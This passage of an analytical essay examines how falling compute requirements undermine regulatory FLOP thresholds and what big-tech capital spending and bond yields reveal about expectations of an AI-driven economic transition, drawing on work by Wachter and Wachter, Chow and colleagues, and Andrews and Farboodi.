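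It would also mean that progress in algorithms partly depends on progress in chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, and capability stalls soon after compute stops growing. Whether this would stop AI from improving itself on a fixed stock of chips is a separate dispute. But Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so scale can't be the only source of progress. Better data explains that improvement more easily.

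*Secret Sauce*, by contrast, found the largest gains well below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This may conflict less than it seems with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who measured architectures trained from scratch. The small models that companies release can also benefit from better data and from imitating larger models.

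Price data give some support to the figure of threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the matching figures measure different things. If so, their agreement may be a coincidence.

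### What this does to a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, it falls tenfold every $12/\log_{10} g$ months. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Months until a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 25 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
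| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 10 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 7 | 2.8 × 10²² |

These estimates matter to regulators, who have used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, set one at 10²⁶. A capability that first appears in a model just above the American threshold would be achievable in a model below the European threshold after 25 months on the slowest estimate and 7 months on the fastest.

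While the same fixed threshold misses more of what small companies can do, it also catches more and more of the leading developers' ordinary models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which means tenfold growth in 20 months.

Regulators could lower their thresholds, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. But if the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the Commission would have to lower the threshold 216-fold over three years, to about 5 × 10²², to keep covering that capability, and would bring in many harmless models. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that the hardware needed eventually becomes too small to monitor. A 10 MW data centre, near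 the limit of what satellites reliably detect, would need four years today to match the result of today's largest published training run. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, a data centre of that size could match it in 100 days about two and a half years from now. If it falls 16-fold a year, the 100-day run would be possible in about a year.

That assumes small projects get the full gain. If most of the improvement appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a hidden project would get less of it, unless it could copy a better model.

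### GPT-5 and the move to reinforcement learning

Until 2025, each new generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was still better at many useful tasks.

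Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift in the share of compute from pre-training to post-training. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, but the new methods could give the same performance for $20 million and $2 million.

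OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use the same base model as the older GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone.

The training compute of individual models has been a misleading guide to recent AI progress. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the largest models were not among the best. The small increase in the best models' compute looked like a slowdown, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

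Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so its total use of computing power did not fall. That total would have been a better guide to how capable its models were than the computing power used in the final training run.

Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training compute could grow very fast while it was a tiny share of the total, but once it is comparable to pre-training compute, further growth requires a much larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6 model, but there are few if any public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

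### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release and used less training compute. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people took this to be the full cost of a leading model, but it excluded earlier research and experiments, staff, the purchase of the chips and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

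On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Investors seem to have reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Nvidia went on to sell far more, and its data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Cheaper training can raise demand for chips because developers can attempt more with each chip and more people can afford the resulting models.

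DeepSeek's efficiency was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. If the compute needed for a capability falls severalfold a year, some developer should match a leading model with much less compute within months, especially if it can train on that model's output. DeepSeek's efficiency has more lasting consequences for regulation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the European threshold, but scored 65.9 on the index that Scher used, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4.

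### Computing at the time of use

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of text they produce in the process, so each equal gain takes several times as much computing as the last. A model's capability therefore now depends on how long it runs, and it can do more for a user who can pay for a longer run.

Developers can trade compute used in training against compute used when the model runs. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training reduces the compute needed for each use by about a factor of 10. Conversely, *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. It also found that none of the existing threshold rules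 places obligations on compute at the time of use.

How much the cost of running a model matters depends on the task. Scher plays it down for misuse, citing a study in which AI-written attacks on software cost about $24 per success. At that price, the main question is whether a model can do the task at all. One of his critics replied that the running cost is significant for work at the limit of what models can usefully do. An AI transition would be closer to this second case, because systems would be doing long and difficult work all day.

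### Why chips still matter

Developers need computing power both to find better methods and to use them. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. Some experiments have to be large because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Restricting compute might therefore slow algorithmic progress, although *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that even strict caps would have allowed about half of the innovations it catalogued. A company with many chips can try more ideas, and the resulting efficiency gains look to outsiders like an alternative to compute, even though compute helped produce them.

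Widespread use of AI also requires many chips. Epoch AI's 2023 framework cites an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what one H100 can do. If software became as productive per operation as a brain, the 15 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2026 could do the work of about 15 million people, or a few times that if they ran around the clock. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and better algorithms could change the answer a lot. Still, the calculation suggests that an economy could have AI capable of most human work but far too few chips to do it.

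A developer with a large stock of chips does not keep a capability to itself for long. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI finds that even models small enough for a personal computer catch up in less than a year. If such a model used a tenth of the training compute of the one it matches, efficiency rose at least tenfold within a year, which fits the higher estimates better than the lower ones. Once a dangerous capability appears in a leading model, governments may have less than a year before anyone can download a model that has it and run it without restrictions.

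## What does capital spending reveal about what companies expect?

The largest technology companies would not be spending so much on AI hardware unless they expected it to earn far more than their computers earned in 2022. Their capital spending is much weaker evidence that they expect an AI transition. AI could be profitable enough to justify most of the spending so far without ever coming close to doing most human work, and rivalry or misplaced optimism could explain some of it.

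In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer from this spending how much companies expect AI to earn. The table, in billions of dollars, uses their figures from company filings for 2022 to 2025 and the estimates they made in June 2026. The newer plans for Amazon and Microsoft come from CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), and those for the other companies come from International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026).

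| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June estimate) | 2026 (latest plans) | 2027 (June estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 74 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 800 | 1,090 |
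| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

Oracle's financial year ends in May, so its 2026 figure is an average of two financial years. The bottom row compares worldwide spending with American GDP, which overstates the share of the American economy involved. Even so, the row's 2026 figure is well above the late-1990s peak in telecommunications investment, which was about 1.5% of GDP.

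Amazon has promised only that its capital spending in 2027 will be "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Moody's, a credit rating agency, expects the five companies and the cloud provider CoreWeave to spend over $1 trillion that year, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast of more than $1.5 trillion from the research firm TrendForce, whose total also includes four Chinese companies.

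### Why the totals mislead

Some of this money is unrelated to AI. Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and its earlier figures include warehouses for its online shop.

The totals also leave out a good deal of AI spending. Technology companies rent computing power from "neoclouds", firms such as CoreWeave that own data centres and chips. The rent often counts as a running cost rather than capital spending, and the hardware appears in the neocloud's accounts. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four neoclouds and xAI spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $40 billion in 2025. For 2026, *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) lists planned investment of $38 billion at CoreWeave, $27 billion at its competitor Nebius and $85.6 billion at SpaceX, which now owns xAI but also builds rockets.

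Companies have signed leases for data centres that they will occupy later. Microsoft's commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Moody's puts the total for the five companies at about $1 trillion.

Counting finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, can nearly double a company's reported capital spending. Microsoft's filings show $19.4 billion of spending on property and equipment from July to September 2025, but its headline figure for the quarter was about $35 billion because it included all finance leases. The table mixes the two measures, since Microsoft's $170 billion plan includes finance leases and its figures up to 2025 mostly don't.

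The columns don't line up in time either. Microsoft's 2025 column ends in June 2025 and its 2026 columns begin in January 2026, so the $49.3 billion it spent in between is missing from both. The June estimates leave a similar gap of about $20 billion for Oracle. These gaps account for part of the apparent jump between 2025 and 2026.

Finally, memory chips have become more expensive, which raises capex without adding computing power. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026) attributes the increase in Amazon's 2026 plan, from $200 billion to $220 billion, to memory shortages. Estimates of computing power based on capex should correct for this. The correction matters less for judging what companies expect to earn, because a company that pays more for the same chips has to earn more from them.

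### How noisy the figures are

Capex has repeatedly surprised analysts. Barron's (2026) found in August that analysts had raised their estimates of the five companies' capex for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183% since their first forecasts, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the previous decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. But analysts rely heavily on what the companies tell them, so their revisions add little independent evidence about AI.

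In late October 2026, Microsoft reported quarterly capex of $45.2 billion, below the roughly $50 billion it had told investors to expect. Shares in several neoclouds fell about 5%. According to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN, APLD Stocks Drop After Microsoft Capex Falls Short*, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed outside suppliers for delivering computing capacity late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) accepts that explanation because revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48% and Hood expected capex to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Her explanation suggests that Microsoft books some rented capacity as capex. If so, adding the neoclouds' spending to Microsoft's would count some machines twice.

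That same week, Alphabet reported spending $3.7 billion less than analysts expected, and Amazon about $20 billion more. Together with Microsoft, they had spent roughly $11 billion more than forecast, though an observer who looked only at Microsoft and Alphabet might have concluded that the boom was fading.

What companies buy may be more informative than how much they spend. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that 75% of Microsoft's capex in that quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Processors have to pay for themselves within a few years, while buildings last long enough to be useful even if demand comes later. The shift therefore suggests confidence about demand in the next few years, but it is little evidence of what Microsoft expects in the 2030s.

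In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow, the money its operations generate minus capital spending, was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that the deficit grew from $5.9 billion to $9.07 billion in the third quarter, when analysts had expected Alphabet to roughly break even. Capital spending was lower than analysts had forecast, so it can't explain why the deficit was worse than they expected. Advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below expectations.

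### From spending to expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter infer what managers believe about AI from what their companies spend on it, an approach called revealed preference. Managers can say anything about AI, but a company that invests hundreds of billions of dollars and earns too little in return could go bankrupt. If managers are not knowingly losing money, we can infer from their investment the minimum they expect AI to earn.

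The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output is

$$Y=z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

where $K$ is its capital, $z$ is its productivity and $\alpha$, set at one third, is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. A company keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost, which is the return investors require, $r$, plus depreciation, $\delta$. Wachter and Wachter set these at 15% and 25% a year, so the last dollar of capital must earn 40 cents a year:

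$$\alpha\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{1-\alpha}=r+\delta$$

The left side depends only on the ratio of productivity, $z$, to capital, $K$. If productivity doubles, companies must double their capital to restore the ratio, so the desired capital stock rises in proportion to productivity. We can therefore infer productivity growth from capital growth as long as the return investors require stays constant, whatever its level.

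In 2022, the five companies invested $155 billion. If this only replaced equipment that was wearing out at 25% a year, their capital was worth $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. On the June estimates, they will invest a total of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Wachter and Wachter suppose, for simplicity, that productivity rose by a factor $G$ just before 2024 and that companies expanded at once. The total then covers a year's depreciation on the old stock, the expansion itself, and three years' depreciation on the larger stock:

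$$2{,}452=620\,\big[\,0.25+(G-1)+3\times 0.25\,G\,\big]$$

This gives $G\approx 2.7$. Yearly investment rises sevenfold, from $155 billion to $1,090 billion, but the capital stock rises only 2.7-fold because much of the increase is a one-off expansion. Once companies finished expanding, they would need only about $420 billion a year to replace what wore out.

The factor of 2.7 combines everything that lets the sector earn more from its capital, which could include better models, more customers and higher prices, so it does not measure how capable AI is.

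### The scenarios to 2030

In the model, the AI sector produced about 3.1% of GDP before the boom. Growing to 2.7 times that size adds 1.7 times 3.1%, or a little over 5% of GDP. To allow for further progress, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
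|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty, so most of the range from 5 to 58 points comes from that assumption.

Five points would still be a large effect. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. But AI would not be doing most of the work in an economy it had made 5% larger.

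The spending also implies far less AI output than some AI leaders predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a coming "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year. To produce that much, the AI sector would have to grow about 22-fold from its level at the end of 2027. That would take three further jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario.

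Capital spending would be a late sign of such a jump. In the model, investment rises in 2028 because companies know that a jump is possible, but it rises by the same amount in every scenario. It starts to differ between scenarios only in 2029, after companies have seen whether productivity has risen.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The estimate for 2027 makes up about 44% of the investment in the calculation, and no company had issued formal guidance for that year by June. If spending in 2027 just matched the June estimate for 2026, the factor would fall only from 2.7 to 2.4.

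Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the estimate is too low because it assumes companies expanded at once. Adding each year's investment and subtracting 25% for depreciation gives a capital stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the 2022 level.

The factor also depends on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If half was for other purposes and stayed constant, AI capital started at $310 billion and the factor rises to 4.4. The moderate scenario's 5% barely changes, because the extra capital is the same in dollars. The singularity scenario changes much more, because three 4.4-fold increases would add well over 100% to GDP.

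Companies disagree about how quickly AI hardware loses its value. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six, which raises reported profits. Amazon had also moved to six years, but in 2025 it returned to five for some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. If depreciation were 15% a year instead of 25%, the productivity factor would be 2.2. Cheaper funding could not explain much of the boom, since even a fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would raise the desired capital stock only 1.2-fold.

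The hardest assumption to defend is that before 2028 companies act as if no further jump in productivity is possible. In the model, a 50% chance of a jump in the following year makes companies want 1.8 times as much capital, even if the jump never comes. Managers may already be building partly because they think AI might become much more productive. In that case, the gain they have already seen is smaller than 2.7-fold, and some of the capital spending is a bet on a jump they consider possible but perhaps unlikely. We can't tell from the investment data how much of the spending is a response to past gains and how much is a bet on future ones.

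The calculation also assumes that the investment has zero net present value, meaning it exactly repays its cost plus the return investors require. Companies that expect to do better than break even must expect a larger productivity gain than the calculation implies. Managers who are too optimistic will have invested more than the true gain justifies.

### Is it a bubble?

Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, and customers may likewise be unwilling to pay for much more AI. Wachter and Wachter write that the boom will be the largest misallocation of capital in history if the gains never come.

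They answer the comparison with past bubbles by pointing to the American railways. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railway companies abandoned 63% of it, but only decades later and mainly because of competition from cars and highways. Output per person had nearly tripled during the railway era. They argue that overbuilding therefore doesn't show that the technology was unimportant.

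The comparison has two weaknesses. Railways were only one cause of growth over those 60 years, and track lasts much longer than chips. If demand for AI arrived five years late, most of today's processors would have little value left.

Jessica Wachter replied more directly, telling Barron's that the rapidly growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that people will pay for AI. This is good evidence of demand, but the companies could still build too much even if customers value the product highly. Barron's also quotes the financial historian John Turner, who calls such episodes "useful bubbles" because investors may lose money while society keeps the infrastructure. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence that a transition was far off.

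### Is it a race?

Companies might also overspend because their rivals are spending. Wachter and Wachter cite work from 1980 by Dasgupta and Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes the whole market. Each company invests as if it might win, so together they invest more than the market can repay. 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company has to invest to keep its lead. Keeping that lead would be a good reason to spend even if AI didn't make the market any bigger.

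In reply, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. So each company must expect a large return on its own investment, even if it ignores its rivals.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the five companies may all be expecting to win the same customers. Each forecast could be reasonable by itself while the total is impossible, and GDP depends on the total. Wachter and Wachter concede that if some of the companies fail, the capital stock and the resulting growth will be smaller. They also note that companies protecting a monopoly would invest less than the productivity gain justifies, which would bias the estimate downward.

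### Who is paying?

A company that pays for AI out of its own profits has to convince only its managers and shareholders, but profits no longer cover the spending at most of the five companies. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that the five bought $230.4 billion of property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. Their operations brought in about $199 billion, and only Microsoft's brought in enough to cover its own purchases.

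The others are using savings or raising money. Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in new shares in its 2026 financial year, according to IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). Moody's counts about $770 billion of debt at the five companies in mid-2026. It also counts $2.8 trillion of commitments that are mostly not included in the debt figure, including the leases that have not yet begun.

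Loans to neoclouds show more about what lenders expect from AI than loans to Alphabet or Amazon do. Someone who lends to Alphabet or Amazon can be repaid from a very profitable advertising or cloud business, and so needs to believe only that the company will survive. Neoclouds have little business outside AI, so their ability to repay depends much more on demand for it.

But some of the neoclouds' funding comes from their own suppliers. CoreWeave's capex in 2025 was $21.5 billion, including equipment bought on credit from manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia. The amount financed this way grew 12.5-fold in a year. When Nvidia sells CoreWeave chips on credit, the sale partly reflects Nvidia's optimism. It also looks like demand from an independent customer, although Nvidia will bear part of the loss if CoreWeave can't pay.

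Similar ties exist across the rest of the industry. Alphabet has committed or set aside more than $70 billion in guarantees and similar support for other companies' infrastructure. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which has committed to using up to five gigawatts of Amazon's chips. Amazon (2026) recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic investments in a single quarter of 2025. Oracle's customers finance it by paying in advance or bringing their own chips. Its capex excludes the chips that customers bring, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that its data centres may hold up to twice as much computing hardware as its capex suggests.

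Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI to paying customers, so these ties don't make the demand fake. But because of them, spending by a supplier, a cloud company and an AI developer may all reflect one belief about AI.

Borrowing also makes a future fall in capital spending harder to interpret. PYMNTS Intelligence reports that in a November 2026 Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut within six months. Moody's analysts warn that if cash continues to lag behind investment, higher financing costs could eventually restrain spending. Companies might then cut back because credit had become expensive, even if they expected as much from AI as before.

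## Do interest rates and share prices show that investors expect a transition?

Interest rates give little sign that investors think explosive economic growth is likely in the next few decades. But economists disagree about whether such a belief would raise rates, and US government bond yields have tended to fall when AI developers release better models. Share prices are even harder to interpret.

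Bond yields are an attractive indicator because the US government pays its lenders the same amount whichever AI company succeeds. The most relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, show it fairly directly for loans of up to 30 years.

### Why a transition should raise interest rates

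Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the idea that people like to spread their spending over their lives. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save today and may want to borrow, while someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save for 2040. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so the real interest rate has to rise to attract enough lenders.

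If we write the risk of extinction as a separate term, their formula is

$$r\approx\rho+h+\frac{g}{\sigma}-\frac{V}{2\sigma^{2}}$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience (the return people want just for waiting), $h$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $V$ is the variance of that growth, which measures how uncertain it is. The term $\sigma$ measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2. When $\sigma$ is lower, growth raises the interest rate more.

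With $\sigma=1$, impatience of 1%, growth of 1% and no risk or uncertainty, the real interest rate is 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If everyone were instead certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

Nobody is certain of that, so a small chance is a more useful case. Suppose there is a 2% chance that consumption grows by 30% over the next year, and a 98% chance that it grows by 1%. When $\sigma=1$, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The price today of a dollar paid in a year is then

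$$\frac{1}{1.01}\left(\frac{0.98}{1.01}+\frac{0.02}{1.30}\right)\approx 0.976,$$

which is an interest rate of about 2.5%. Longer loans react more, because explosive growth could begin in any year before the lender gets the money back. The table extends the calculation to longer loans, assuming that growth of 30% continues once it has begun.

| Yearly chance | One-year rate | 10-year rate | 30-year rate |
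|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of either | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2% chance that explosive growth begins | 2.5% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 7% chance that explosive growth begins | 3.6% | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| 2% chance of extinction | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

If explosive growth had a 7% chance of beginning each year, it would be about as likely as not to begin within ten years, and real interest rates would be far above recent levels. Over 30 years, a small chance of explosive growth raises the real rate almost as much as the same chance of extinction, because extra money is worth very little to people who are hundreds of times richer. A high real rate therefore wouldn't show whether investors expected explosive growth or feared extinction.

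In May 2023, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% and the one-year rate was 1.2%. The 30-year rate is better evidence of whether investors expect a transition, because a one-year loan hardly depends on what happens in the 2030s. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) therefore made too strong a claim when it called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with the arrival of AGI within 20 years. In the earlier essay *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded more cautiously from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

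### Does faster growth raise rates in practice?

Many earlier studies found only a weak link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues think this is partly because economists usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which is a poor measure of it. They use yields on inflation-linked bonds instead. For a larger group of countries without such bonds, they subtract professional forecasters' ten-year inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. The forecasts cover 89 countries.

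Inflation-linked yields were about 0.6 percentage points higher where forecasters expected growth over the next ten years to be one point higher. When growth forecasts changed, real rates moved in the same direction, on average by about half a point for each point of change in the forecast. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. There is less evidence for this last pattern than there appears to be, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

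Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates, and usually less than 10%. Most movements in interest rates therefore have other causes, and a rise of a point or so is weak evidence about AI. A very large rise would be harder to attribute to other causes. If real rates rose by half a point for each point of growth, up to 30% growth, they would rise by about 15 points. It is very uncertain whether that relationship would hold, because no country in the data has grown nearly that fast.

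There is much less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. This supports the claim that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but they may react differently to a danger that threatens everyone.

The paper has since gone through several versions. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites one from June 2026, which again finds higher medium-term real rates where expected and actual growth are higher. Its appendix also discusses cases in which people expect faster growth but real rates stay flat or fall.

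### Why rates might stay low anyway

Investors may be wrong, and correcting their mistake may not be very profitable. A trader who thinks long-term rates are too low can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays only when other investors change their minds, which might take ten years. By then, the profit would matter little to the trader if AI had made everyone rich, and not at all if it had killed everyone. Traders gain much more from correcting ordinary mistakes in bond prices. Chow and colleagues' argument requires enough traders to act on their expectations about AI years ahead. It doesn't require every household to think about AI, because rates would still rise if only investors in financial markets expected the transition.

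Uncertainty can also keep rates down. Someone who might become rich but might equally lose their job to a machine has good reason to save. The term with the minus sign in the formula represents this effect. With $\sigma=1$, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in yearly growth lowers the real rate by two points, enough to cancel the effect of two extra points of expected growth. With $\sigma=0.5$, the same uncertainty lowers the rate by eight points, while two extra points of expected growth would raise it by only four.

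Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", since it can mean more of the same goods or goods that nobody can buy today. A person with plenty of food and clothing might still save eagerly for a treatment that adds 30 years of healthy life, if they expected it to go on sale in 2040. Chow and colleagues accept that a steady supply of new goods could keep money valuable even as people got much richer. In that case growth would not raise rates, although the prospect of extinction still would.

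The effect on interest rates also depends on who gets the gains. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In his abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he warns against treating long-term bond yields as a signal of what markets expect. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the rate falls because AI shifts wealth towards people who own shares and other risky assets. People who mainly hold safe bonds may expect to consume less, even while the economy as a whole consumes more, so they save more and accept a lower return. In the model, the extra return that investors get from shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

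An earlier model by the same economist gives the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI takes over people's work, each household's share of the new AI labour depends on its wealth at that moment. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. They accept a lower return on capital used in production because owning it also gives them a claim on future AI labour. Lenders presumably want compensation for giving up that claim. If shares of AI labour are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before any breakthrough, compared with about 3% without the competition.

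Two papers by the same economist, a little over a year apart, predict interest rates near zero or above 10%, depending on how households share the gains. If investors expect AI soon, moderate real rates are evidence against the 2025 model's forecast, but they fit the 2026 model reasonably well. Rates that stay low are therefore only weak evidence about AI for anyone unsure which model is more accurate.

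### What happens to yields when a new model comes out

Low rates could have many causes, so economists have also looked at how yields change when investors learn something about AI. The July 2026 version of the paper by Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall came in the three weeks before a release and shortly afterwards. Yields may have started falling early because some outsiders had access to models before the public did.

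Thirty dates is a small sample, and many other events moved bond prices in those years. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared the real release dates with random ones. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each calendar year, and counted how often these sets showed equally large changes. They also ran a stricter test that kept the pattern of releases but shifted the yield series backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days.

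Finally, they split the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of yield changes at least as large as those observed if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for the number of different bonds tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

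| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
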